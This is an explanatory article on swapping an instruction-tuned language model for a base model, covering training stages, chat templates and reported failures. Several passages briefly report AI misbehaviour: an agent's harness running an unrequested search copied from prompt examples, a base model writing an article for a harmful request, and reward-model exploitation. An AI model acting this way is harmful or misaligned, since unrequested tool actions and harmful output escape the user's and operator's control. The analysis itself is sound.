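# Replacing an Instruction-Tuned Language Model with a Raw Base Model: What Breaks and What Post-Training Provides

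## Base models, post-training and chat formats

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to sequences of text. Its developer first trains it on trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, books, papers and code, solely to predict the next token. This phase is called pretraining, and the network at the end of it is a base model. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the agents that write and run software, are post-trained models. Their developers trained a base model further on requests with good responses, judgements of which of two responses is better, and tasks whose results a program can check. All of this later training is called post-training. The term comes from OpenAI, which first made it prominent with the release of GPT-4 in 2023, according to Lambert (2026) in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*.

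A base model and the post-trained model built from it normally share an architecture and size, and the same serving software runs both. An operator can therefore swap one for the other by changing the model name in a settings file, leaving the rest of the product unchanged. The product's output then depends on how the model was trained and on the format in which the product sends it text.

### Next-token prediction and sampling

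A tokenizer first cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which in some recent open models holds about 250,000 entries. For a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the model computes the probability of each token from the tokens before it, and the probability of the whole sequence is the product. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, defines a language model by this product. Written out factor by factor, it is:

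$$P_\theta(x) = P_\theta(x_1)\; P_\theta(x_2 \mid x_1)\; P_\theta(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \cdots P_\theta(x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining adjusts them to make the following loss small, averaged over the training text:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the loss; if it gave 0.01, the position adds 4.6. The loss weights every token equally and doesn't account for who wrote a passage, whether it is a question or an answer, or whether anyone would find the continuation useful.

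To generate text, the serving software runs the model on the text so far, draws one token from the resulting distribution, appends it and starts again. Two settings govern the draw. Temperature, $T$, rescales the scores $z_i$ that the network gives to the entries of the vocabulary before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the model's distribution is unchanged. Lower values concentrate probability on the most likely candidates, and in the limit as $T$ approaches zero the software always picks the top one. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely candidates whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

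If four candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 0.83, 0.14, 0.02 and 0.01, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 0.43, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.12. A top-p of 0.9 keeps three candidates at a temperature of 1 but only two at 0.5. The two settings therefore interact, and a pair that suits a post-trained model may not suit its base model, whose distribution may be flatter or steeper at the same point in the text.

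A base model's vocabulary usually includes a few tokens that don't represent text, including one for the beginning of a sequence and one for its end. According to Lambert, the loop stops when the model produces the end-of-sequence token or fills its context window, the maximum length of text it can process. Operators normally set a lower length limit as well. In pretraining, the end-of-sequence token marks the end of a document, not the end of a reply, so base models differ in how they handle replies.

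### One conversation in two formats

If a person asks "What is the capital of France?" and an assistant answers "Paris," the conversation as plain text is a question, a line break and a one-word answer. Quizzes, school exercises and web forums contain many passages like this, so the format is well represented in a base model's training text.

A product instead wraps the conversation in a chat template, a fixed markup that turns a list of messages into one sequence of tokens with a labelled turn for each speaker. The usual labels are "system" for the operator's standing instructions, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. The table below follows a common template derived from OpenAI's Chat Markup Language, omits the optional system turn and treats each word as one token. The last column shows how often each token has the same role in a base model's pretraining text, assuming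 the developer kept chat markup out of that text.

| Position | Token | Supplied by | In this role in pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beginning-of-sequence token | software | common, at the start of documents |
| 2 | marker that opens a turn | software | never |
| 3 | user | software | rare: a common word, seldom a speaker's label |
| 4 | line break | software | common |
| 5–11 | What · is · the · capital · of · France · ? | person | common |
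| 12 | end-of-turn token | software | never |
| 13 | line break | software | common |
| 14 | marker that opens a turn | software | never |
| 15 | assistant | software | rare: a common word, seldom a speaker's label |
| 16 | line break | software | common |
| 17–18 | Paris · . | model | common |
| 19 | end-of-turn token | model | never |

The person typed seven of the sixteen tokens the model received. The prompt ends just after the label of an assistant turn, which cues a post-trained model to write the assistant's words. The marker at position 19 differs from the others because the model has to produce it. A network that never saw this token in training has not learned to give it much probability.

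Templates vary on this point. Lambert prints two, from the open models Zephyr and Tülu, that end the assistant's turn with a general end-of-text token of the kind that also ends documents in pretraining. For these templates, the last row of the table would read "common, but at the end of documents". Many templates also include markers for tool calls, which are a model's requests for outside software to run a search or execute a command.

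The harness is the software around a model that builds its prompt, reads its output and runs its tool calls. A chat website has a simple harness, while coding agents have elaborate ones. Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, the release notes for a family of open models, names OpenCode, Cline and Kilo Code as harnesses for which the company trained its assistant. A harness can also end a reply by cutting off generation at a stop sequence, a string set by the operator, such as the label that would open the next speaker's turn. This works on any model, including one that would keep writing instead of producing an end-of-turn token.

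### The stages of post-training

Instruction tuning supplies examples of what a good response looks like, token by token. The developer collects pairs of a request $x$ and a response $y$, puts them into the chat template and continues training with the pretraining loss, restricted to the response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

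The request stays in the context, but its tokens don't count toward the loss, so the model isn't trained to write users' questions. The response includes the token that ends the turn, so position 19 of the table gets a direct training signal. In conversations with several turns, some developers compute the loss on only the last assistant turn and others on all of them. The learning rate is lower than in pretraining. For OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the peak rate fell from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1 \times 10^{-5}$. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), which most later recipes follow, used about 10,000 examples at this stage, and Tülu 3 (2024) used about a million.

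Instruction tuning usually leaves the request out of the loss, but including it can help. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Shi, 2025) compared the two approaches on seven instruction datasets. Including the request worked best when requests were long and responses short, or when there were few examples. The resulting model fitted the training responses less closely but predicted unseen responses better, which suggests less overfitting.

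Preference training supplies a comparison: of two complete responses to the same request, which one is better. In its older form it has two steps. The developer first trains a reward model, a language model with an extra output that gives a response a single score $r(x, y)$. The training data are pairs in which a judge chose $y_c$ and rejected $y_r$, and the probability of that choice depends only on the difference in score:

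$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The model in training, which the literature calls the policy $\pi$, then writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning shifts probability towards the ones with high scores. The reward model is only an approximation of what people prefer, and a policy that pursues it without limit drifts into text that scores well and reads badly. The objective therefore includes a penalty for distance from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the instruction-tuned model from which this stage began:

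$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average, over the policy's own responses, of $\log(\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$. If a response is twenty times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, its penalty is $\beta \log 20$, or about $3\beta$. The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the policy can move from its starting point to increase reward.

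Direct preference optimization, which appeared in May 2023, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends only on the request, so it cancels when one subtracts the score of the rejected response from the score of the chosen one. Putting the difference into the preference formula leaves a loss that a developer can compute directly from the stored pairs:

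$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big)$$

Here $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the change in the log-probability of a response $y$ from the reference model to the trained model. Training lowers the loss by increasing $\Delta$ for the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In the idealized case of an exact solution, preference training only reweights responses that the reference model could already produce. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor, so a probability of zero stays at zero.

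Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards the model for results that can be verified, such as a correct answer to an equation or code that passes its tests. The objective has the same form as the one above, with a program in place of the reward model. Lambert notes that many developers drop the penalty because this kind of reward is harder to exploit and the policy then has more room to explore. For each problem, the developer samples several rollouts, which are complete attempts at the task, and trains the model to make the better ones more likely. If all of them succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, so many teams first run the starting model on every problem, say 16 times, and keep the problems it solves between 20 and 80 percent of the time.

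A rollout is one long answer for a mathematics problem, but a whole working session for an agent, including tool calls and their results. Lambert shows figures from one day of a production run at Microsoft AI, where the median rollout took 7 minutes and a single turn in mathematics and science, and 93 minutes and 249 turns in software engineering.

The order and weight of the stages have changed quickly. InstructGPT's training had one round each of instruction tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 added a small final run on checkable tasks, and DeepSeek's R1, in January 2025, made large-scale reinforcement learning the main stage. In 2026, several developers train specialist models and then distil them into one. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that pretraining's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined compute falls from 67 percent in early 2024 to 7 percent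 at the end of 2026, while post-training's share rises from 5 to 55 percent. These are an outsider's estimates, and the figures for the latest quarters are projections, but the direction fits what the laboratories publish about their methods.

Researchers disagree about how much of an assistant's ability comes from pretraining and how much from post-training. Under the "superficial alignment hypothesis", pretraining provides nearly all knowledge and skill, and post-training selects a format for conversation. Lambert agrees that a base model has a great deal of ability that next-token prediction does not bring out. But he rejects the word "superficial" because reinforcement learning on mathematics alone can raise a base model's scores on a range of reasoning tests. He expects that only light post-training recipes merely extract ability the base model already has. If he is right, an operator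 who goes back to the base model gives up more in 2026 than in 2023.

### Why a recent base model is seldom raw

Most models labeled "base" no longer fit a clean division between pretraining and post-training. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, people have posted chatbot transcripts in forums, articles and code repositories, and web crawls collect them. The training text of OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, a base model that an EU-funded consortium released in December 2026, runs to the end of 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release. A model can learn to write like an assistant from such text before anyone gives it an instruction to follow.

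Developers also add machine-written text on purpose. Arcee AI trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens. Other models produced over 8 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages, code and mathematics.

The most direct addition comes late in pretraining, in a phase of selected data that many developers call midtraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full composition of this phase for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. After up to 5.9 trillion tokens of ordinary pretraining, the models were trained on 100 billion tokens of midtraining data. About 6 percent of these, or roughly a thousandth of all the tokens, were instruction data, including a version of the set that Tülu 3 used for instruction tuning. Another 8 percent were thinking traces, which are step-by-step reasoning from post-trained models such as GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and 14 percent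 were synthetic questions with answers. The team also trained a version without the instruction data and thinking traces, at the same total length. The version with them scored higher on every group of tests for base models, averaging 50.7 against 48.8, with the largest gain in mathematics, from 43.1 to 48.7. A developer who wants a competitive base model thus has a reason to include such data even if nobody turns the model into an assistant.

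Olmo 3 Base was therefore trained on many conversations, but as plain text with blank lines between the messages. Ettinger and colleagues left out the chat markers after comparing the options in short training runs. When the training data included the markers, the model produced them in its output at test time, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0. The team attributes most of the drop to the program that extracts the answers, which could not handle the stray markers. When ordinary words replaced the markers in the same template, the score was 46.02, so the problem was the use of tokens that were new to the model, and the conversation layout itself did little harm.

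Qwen, Alibaba's model team, made the opposite choice for Qwen3.5-9B-Base in February 2026. According to its model card, the release is "pre-trained only" and unsuited to direct interaction, but its chat markers were trained so that users can adapt the model efficiently with the official template. The "never" entries in the table above are therefore wrong for this base model. The card also lists the training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training", which may be left over from the post-trained version's card. On Qwen's discussion page, a developer asked which description was correct and whether the checkpoint had received any instruction tuning, preference training or tool-use training.

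Some developers now publish earlier checkpoints of the same model for people who want a base model with less instruction data. Arcee AI, which writes that most base releases have instruction data "baked in", released Trinity Large in three versions: a lightly post-trained one, a base model trained on all 17 trillion tokens, and TrueBase, a checkpoint at 10 trillion. According to Arcee AI's model card, *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, this checkpoint was taken before the company added any instruction data and before annealing, the final stretch of pretraining, in which the developer lowers the learning rate towards zero. The crawled text may still contain chatbot transcripts, since the card only describes what the company added.

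The Olmo 3 and Prelude releases go further and include intermediate checkpoints. *Prelude 9B* (Cornelißen, 2026) dates the Prelude release to 3 December 2026. That release includes the base model, separate checkpoints from before and after annealing, the training code and logs, and all the training data except the annealing data, which the OpenEuroLLM consortium is still preparing. The consortium saved a checkpoint every 2,400 training steps, or about every 20 billion tokens, so a researcher can give the same prompt to successive checkpoints and look for the point where the continuations begin to resemble an assistant's. It describes Prelude as "a base model, not an assistant", without instruction tuning or safety filtering, and plans to release a post-trained version within weeks.

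## Two reported swaps and what went wrong

ANIMA is an AI agent that its developer, Gerald Teeple, hosts locally. It stores beliefs, memories and observations about itself for use in later sessions. In *Why Persistent AI Agents Fail*, Teeple argues that most agents of this kind go wrong within a week because nobody checks what they store. An agent might record that its owner values intellectual rigor, then record rigor as a value of its own, and both notes feed into every later conversation. Teeple therefore requires new beliefs to be approved, by software in obvious cases and by him in the rest.

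He also wants ANIMA to describe what is measurably happening in the system and leave open what it means, a middle course he calls observational framing. He counts both "I'm just a language model" and claims of deep feeling as failures.

On the agent's third day, when the store held 26 beliefs and 8 self-observations, Teeple replaced its post-trained model with a base model. In *The Base Model Problem Nobody Warns You About*, he says he did so because of the old model's flattery, hedging, formulaic answers and, above all, its habit of ending replies with a question. Four rounds of prompt changes had cut the closing questions from 7 replies in 10 to 2 in 10, but he could not get rid of the rest. (If the second figure comes from ten replies, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent.) He concluded that prompts alone cannot override training. He reasoned that a base model would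 have no such habits and that ANIMA's own beliefs, corrections and approval gates could shape its behavior instead.

### Four failures in one day

The first failure came within hours. The model kept repeating the line "still just a machine but sometimes I feel like I'm more than that", with a few words changed each time.

The next began when Teeple typed "Hi An :)". ANIMA's system prompt included examples of how to call a web search tool, and the model reproduced one of them verbatim. The copied text had the form of a tool call, so the harness ran the search, which returned population statistics about Switzerland. The model supplied the wrong text, but the harness also had no check to distinguish a copied example from a real request, so it would have run the same search for any model that produced that string.

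Teeple fixed the copying and tried another greeting. This time the model output "Good to see you again.Jerry", which he describes as a reply, a leaked formatting token and the beginning of an invented next turn, run together. Jerry is Teeple, so the model had started writing his next message.

The last failure came when the model was asked about itself. It wrote "I am not alive in the way living beings experience consciousness", although the system prompt described ANIMA's architecture and Teeple wanted observational framing. The loop and this denial were the two extremes he had set out to avoid.

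Teeple went back to the post-trained model after one day and kept four repairs: a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared; a list of stop sequences; stricter handling of tool calls; and a cleanup step for responses. The first reply after the change was "Good to see you again." Teeple took it as confirmation of a stable baseline because it had no closing question and no invented turn. This is weak evidence, since at a rate of 2 in 10, four in five replies would lack a closing question anyway. The base model had also produced the same five words but continued past them, so a stop sequence in the right place would have made the two outputs identical. Teeple does not report running the base model with all four repairs, which would have shown how much of the trouble they fix.

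Teeple's account shows that these failures can happen quickly in a real agent, but not how often they happen or why. He names neither model and publishes no logs, sampling settings or prompt. Readers also can't tell whether his "zero post-training" model had already seen instruction data, which Arcee AI says is true of most base releases.

### Greetings sent to Mistral 7B and GPT-3

A home test with named models shows some of the same behavior without an agent. In *Before and After Alignment*, Shimo4228 compared the base and instruct versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. The test used Ollama, a program for running models locally. Ollama fetches the instruct version under the model's default name, and the base version has a separate name.

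Shimo4228 first typed "hello" in Japanese. The instruct version returned the greeting and asked how the user was. The base model continued with "hi everyone and welcome back to another anime review" and went on to discuss *Yuru Camp*, a series about camping. This is a reasonable continuation, since many web pages open with a Japanese greeting and few of them are conversations with an assistant.

The second prompt had more structure. It consisted of a question about the ultimate truth of the universe, labelled "Q:", and an empty line labelled "A:". The base model answered ("To be born, to live and then to die"), then wrote a follow-up question, answered that too, and carried on in the same way. Unlike the bare greeting, this layout indicated that an answer came next, but nothing marked the answer as the end of the text. Software that cut the output at the next "Q:" would have returned a short,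 usable reply.

Given part of a Linux terminal session, the base model invented file names and began to write out the contents of a Python script, though no command had run. This matters more in an agent than in a chat window, because a model that continues a terminal log will write the computer's responses as readily as the commands unless the harness stops it first. Shimo4228 also sent both versions a harmful request. The instruct version refused, and the base model wrote an article on the subject.

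Shimo4228 shows one output per prompt and gives no sampling settings, so another run might have produced a different kind of text instead of the anime review. But JoeyC reports a very similar result in *OpenAI GPT-3 API why do I get an unexpected response*, a question on the programming site Stack Overflow. JoeyC sent "Hello, ChatGPT!" to davinci, the base version of GPT-3, and expected something like "Hi, how can I assist". One continuation was a review of a drawing tablet that the supposed writer had received for free. Another was a programming tutorial that described ChatGPT as a bot "powered by Google Assistant". OpenAI had released GPT-3 more than two years before ChatGPT, so the name in the prompt gave the model little information.

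JoeyC's public settings include two penalties on tokens that have already appeared. These penalties are meant to discourage repetition, and they did not make the model reply to the prompt instead of continuing it. Another user blamed the model's age and recommended text-davinci-003. The advice was good, but the explanation was incomplete because OpenAI had also trained the newer model to follow instructions.

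Like Teeple, Ready turned to a base model because of what he disliked in assistants. In *Alignment makes AI less human*, he briefly recalls that the model "started listing examples and just kept going forever", but he found its raw intelligence remarkable and still thinks alignment training removes something valuable.

### When the format is at fault

A post-trained model can produce a similar mess if its prompt has the wrong format. Kholodkov (2023), in *I am getting very strange completions on prompt*, asked GPT-35-Turbo, a post-trained OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud service, for a short horror story about hoar frost. The output first added a 300-word limit to his instructions. Then came the opening lines of a story, followed by hashtags, Python code for calling GPT-3, invented customer questions with answers, and the closing remarks of a blog tutorial. The same prompt had worked with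 an older version of the model. Six days later, a Microsoft colleague replied that the problem came from using ordinary prompts with a model designed for the chat format, and that results came back once the prompts followed that format. He said the company was still investigating another problem, so the format may not explain everything Kholodkov saw.

This makes both swaps harder to interpret. Shimo4228 recommends a plain-text interface for the base model and a chat interface for the instruct version. If the tests followed that advice, each comparison changed the format along with the model. Teeple's leaked formatting token suggests that his harness instead kept the chat markup, which may not have appeared in the base model's training data. Running each model on the same prompts in both formats, several times per combination, would separate the effect of training from that of markup, but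 neither Teeple nor Shimo4228 did this.

With a harness built for the purpose, base models can take part in a chat for long periods. Manifund's *Act I* is a funding appeal for a group chat in which people talk with many AI characters at once. The chat's operator, ampdot, ran several characters on the base version of Llama 405B, a model more than fifty times the size of Mistral 7B. One of them played the French scientist François Arago. Other characters ran on post-trained models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 405B Instruct, and the Instruct model sometimes lapsed into what looked like random tokens. In one incident ampdot describes, the Arago character called in a Claude model to help it return to coherent text.

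The appeal is weak evidence of reliability, because its author was asking for money, chose which highlights to show, and wanted a chaotic environment where odd behavior was welcome. But one of ampdot's observations is relevant to ANIMA. Base models in the chat began to refuse requests after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had done so in the same chat, so a base model can evidently pick up its manner from its context. ANIMA's store had presumably filled up while a post-trained model was running, and if any of that model's stock phrases were in the prompt, the base model may have continued them. Teeple instead attributes the generic denial to the many examples on the internet of AI systems talking about themselves. Both explanations are plausible, and only the full prompt would help to decide between them.

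### Teeple's explanations

Teeple states the causes of his failures as confidently as the failures themselves, but three of his explanations need controlled tests before anyone builds on them.

**Preference training teaches a model not to repeat itself.** Teeple attributes the loop to a lack of this training and to the abundance of AI self-reflection on the web, which acts as a "statistical attractor". His earlier post used the same idea to explain why agents claim to feel and want things. A small experiment suggests that models can loop on other subjects too. *Minimal prompt induction of self talk in base LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, documents at least 20 runs per condition in which the experimenter repeatedly fed the output of the Llama-3-8B base model back to it as input. With "You are a helpful assistant." in the prompt, the model repeated that sentence, and later rounds drifted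 to lines such as "I will fire my entire staff." A longer prompt led to "The poem is poem. The poem is poem."

The procedure encourages repetition, and the experimenter admits that stray text from the command-line program contaminated the control runs. Even so, the repeated material came partly from the prompt and was often not about AI. The ANIMA loop also doesn't show that the lack of preference training in particular was the cause, because instruction tuning teaches a model to end its reply, which leaves less room for a loop to develop. A fair test would count loops in checkpoints of one model after each stage of training, with identical sampling settings.

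Teeple's claim that concrete examples get copied while abstract descriptions work rests on one prompt and, as far as he reports, one copied search. The choice of examples may have caused the problem. If the only sample outputs in a prompt are searches, another search is a likely continuation, and adding a sample greeting might have worked as well as the abstract description did. Teeple also lists few-shot examples, which are concrete samples of the desired behavior placed in the prompt, among the ways to replace post-training, so he cannot mean that examples always fail. A useful test would keep the tool and the greeting fixed, vary only how the prompt explains the tool, and run each version enough times to measure how often the model copies.

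Developers apply the stages of post-training separately and can stop between them. Someone who downloads a finished model more or less has to take all of them or none, since the model's habits come together in one set of weights. According to Shimo4228, the instruct version of Mistral 7B had instruction tuning but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, yet it returned a greeting, answered a question and refused a harmful request. Those behaviors evidently do not depend on reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stage to which Teeple credits most of what he lost. Teeple also writes that this stage draws on "billions of training examples", far more than InstructGPT or Tülu 3 used for instruction tuning.

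Teeple's plans also count against the strict version of his claim. He has postponed using the base model until ANIMA has more beliefs, more mature self-observations and consistent behavior over several turns, and he now regards these as behaviors to train into a custom model. That would still be post-training, but for different habits, and it can work only if a developer can teach a model to end its turn without also teaching it to close with a question.

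## Answering a request and ending the turn

A useful reply has to address the request and then stop. A base model may stop promptly without answering the request, or answer correctly and then keep writing about something else. It may also copy its reply from the prompt, as ANIMA did with its search example.

### A request as the start of a document

"What is the capital of France?" could open a quiz, a geography lesson, a language course or a forum thread. A base model's distribution over continuations is a blend of all of these. If $d$ stands for a kind of document, the probability of a continuation $y$ after a prompt $x$ is:

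$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_d P(d \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, d)$$

The network doesn't compute this sum term by term, but the formula describes what the pretraining loss rewards. Suppose 30 percent of documents with a certain opening go straight to an answer. At a temperature of 1, a well-trained base model will answer in about 30 percent of samples, even if it can produce the fact every time when the prompt is laid out better. Changing the prompt changes $P(d \mid x)$. An empty line labelled "A:" makes a quiz far more likely, so Shimo4228's base model answered a question in that layout, though it had earlier continued a bare greeting as an anime review.

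In an example from Lambert, a base model gives the correct answer but then continues with other facts. He prompted Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued with George W. Bush, then named the governor of Florida, and went on to an executive order, a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained version of the same model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Many web pages that contain a sentence like the one in the prompt are lists of facts about a year, which normally continue after the first entry.

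*The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) goes further, saying that Lucie-7B, an open multilingual model, was released with two instruction-tuned versions partly because foundation models "have not learned basic skills like answering questions". That is too strong as a general statement, since the base models above did answer, though not reliably whenever the text contained a request.

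Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) call the resulting failures "completion traps" in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*. They compared the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and story generation, sampling 100 rollouts for each of 100 prompts per task. One prompt was a request for an original solution to the problem of Clara, a student with a part-time job and a full course load, and ended with the statement that Clara was not sure what to do.

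In the examples that Cheng and colleagues print, none of the three base models produced a solution. Llama's output was the question "How can she decide what steps she should take to solve her problem?" Gemma's output offered partial credit for good ideas and explained how the answer would be graded. Qwen's output introduced an approach but ended at the colon. The first two are sensible continuations of a worksheet, where a question or a grading rule often follows the description of a problem. These replies are also short, so an operator who checks only length or whether the output ended would find nothing wrong.

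Punctuation at the end of a prompt can have the same effect. Many of the coding prompts ended with a closing code fence, the three backticks that end a Markdown code block. The base models often returned nothing after it, probably because many documents in their training text end there. Cheng and colleagues removed the closing fences by hand before measuring, so their coding results don't include this failure, which would affect a product that sent the original prompts.

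The post-trained models made the opposite error. When the task was to finish an incomplete sentence, they sometimes commented on the scene, offered to elaborate or asked what the user wanted. Post-training had made them likely to write conversation even where the user needed a plain continuation. Cheng and colleagues give examples of both errors but don't count them, so their work shows that completion traps occur in three model families but not what share of requests they affect.

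### Copying from the prompt

A base model uses its prompt as a clue to the kind of document and as text to copy. The best-understood copying mechanism involves attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a circuit of two such heads in different layers. The first head records at each position which token came just before it. The second, the induction head, uses these records to attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and raises that token's score. If "A B" appeared earlier and the current token is "A", the circuit makes "B" more likely to come next.

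Suppose an agent's system prompt contains one sample exchange in which the line after "Agent:" is a search for the weather in Oslo. A real user then types a greeting, and the harness ends the prompt with "Agent:". Although the greeting is nothing like the sample, the label is the same. An induction head at the label attends to the token that followed the earlier "Agent:", which is the name of the search tool, and makes that token more likely to come next. If the model produces that name, its output matches the sample for two tokens, then three, and the rest of the call becomes steadily more likely. ANIMA may have copied its search in this way.

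These heads are a normal part of language models. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested ordinary models of 1.7 billion parameters on random sequences that repeat halfway through, so a model can predict the second half only by copying the first. The models had 13 to 15 induction heads by the paper's threshold. The same circuit helps a model reuse a name or keep to a format, so removing it would also do harm.

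A prompt with several near-identical tool calls probably leads to more copying than a prompt with one. In *Repetitions are not all alike*, Mahaut and Franzon (2025) gave Pythia models, a family of open base models, a prompt containing the same sequence twice. When the most likely token was chosen at each step, the models repeated the sequence every time. Their confidence was low for the first new copy and rose sharply with the following ones. The sequences came from text that had already led the same models to repeat themselves, so other text may be less likely to trigger repetition.

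A base model can also copy the meaning of a text while changing its words. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found separate attention heads in four base models that copy whole words or names instead of single tokens. When prompted to repeat a sentence from Nabokov, Llama-2-7b reproduced it exactly, but after they disabled 32 of its token-level heads, it paraphrased the sentence. Llama-3-8b, with token-level heads similarly disabled, rewrote a Python loop from the prompt as an equivalent one-line expression. A filter that checks only for exact copies would therefore miss some of what a base model takes from its examples.

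In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test relevant to Teeple's rule that base models copy concrete examples and follow abstract descriptions. Their prompts define endings for made-up words, such as "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many. Each prompt then shows some completed words, including "zud-or-um" for one big zud, and the model has to form the word for many big wugs. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

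Of the 17 models tested, six gave the copied form at least 70 percent of the two forms' combined probability, and eight gave it at most 30 percent. Size did not explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied while the smaller Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B applied the definitions. The balance can shift during pretraining. Between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens into OLMo-2-7B's pretraining, the requested value (here, "many") overtook the closest example as the main influence on the answer. The model's accuracy on a four-way choice rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it began to write the correct form without being given options at about 3.6 trillion.

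Teeple's rule is therefore too broad. An old or lightly trained base model may well copy its examples, but a recent one can often apply a rule from its prompt without any post-training. However, the task tests only word endings, which are very different from a manual for a search tool, so a model could pass it and still copy a tool call from its examples.

Yang and colleagues also tried to change this behavior through further training. In one run they penalized ten copying heads in a small model until those heads gave almost no attention to the misleading ending, but the model still never wrote the correct form. Extra text that only defined terms and later used them didn't help a larger model either. Documents that defined endings and then required a new combination did work. On this evidence, blocking the wrong continuation is not enough to produce the right one, and a model needs practice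 applying information in its prompt. Instruction tuning provides that practice on a far wider range of requests.

A copied example does the most damage when the harness runs it, as ANIMA's harness did. The examples in a system prompt use the exact format that the harness looks for, so a verbatim copy passes as a real call. An operator can reduce the risk by writing the examples with placeholders that the parser rejects, or by blocking any call whose arguments match an example in the prompt. Neither measure would catch a paraphrased copy or a new search that nobody asked for.

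### Tokens that end a document and tokens that end a turn

At every step, a model gives some probability to the token that ends its output. Cheng and colleagues prove that drawing from a vocabulary with an end token in it is equivalent to making two draws: first whether to stop, and then, if the text continues, which token to add. Let $h_t$ be the chance of stopping at step $t$. The chance that a reply runs past $n$ tokens is then:

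$$P(N > n) = (1 - h_1)(1 - h_2) \cdots (1 - h_n)$$

If the chance of stopping after each token is always 0.5 percent, the mean length is $1/0.005 = 200$ tokens, which sounds reasonable for an assistant, but the lengths vary too widely. About 8 percent of replies run past 500 tokens ($0.995^{500} \approx 0.08$), and about 5 percent end within the first ten. A lower chance of stopping would prevent some of the early endings but produce more long replies, and a higher one would do the reverse. No constant value can adjust the length to the question when one needs a two-token answer and the next needs 400 tokens.

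A real base model's chance of stopping is not constant, because pretraining teaches it where documents end. The training signal is easy to work out. If the network gives the end token a score $z$ and a probability $p$, the slope of the loss with respect to that score is:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = \begin{cases} p - 1 & \text{if the text ends here} \\ p & \text{if it continues} \end{cases}$$

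Training moves the score against the slope, which raises it at the ends of documents and lowers it everywhere else. These increases and decreases balance when $p$ equals the share of similar passages that end at that point. The model therefore assigns a substantial probability to ending after a closing code fence or a line of copyright text, but very little to ending after a sentence in the middle of an article, even if that sentence would fully answer someone's question.

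If an end-of-turn token never occurs in the training text, training lowers its score slightly at every position and never raises it. Over trillions of positions, the model learns not to produce the token, and a chat template in the prompt won't undo that. The end-of-document token is then the only trained way for the model to stop.

A training mistake at Baidu shows how much benchmark scores can depend on that signal. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that the company trained on an additional 200 billion tokens. Its scores rose on 15 of 16 benchmarks but fell from 47.27 to 25.14 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. The BBH score fell because the model kept writing after its answers, not because its reasoning got worse. On 5,545 problems with a fixed set of possible answers, the extracted reply began with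 the correct answer in 69 percent of cases, up from 50 percent before the extra training. But 63 percent of these correct answers were followed by more text, 394 characters on average, and the scoring program rejected them.

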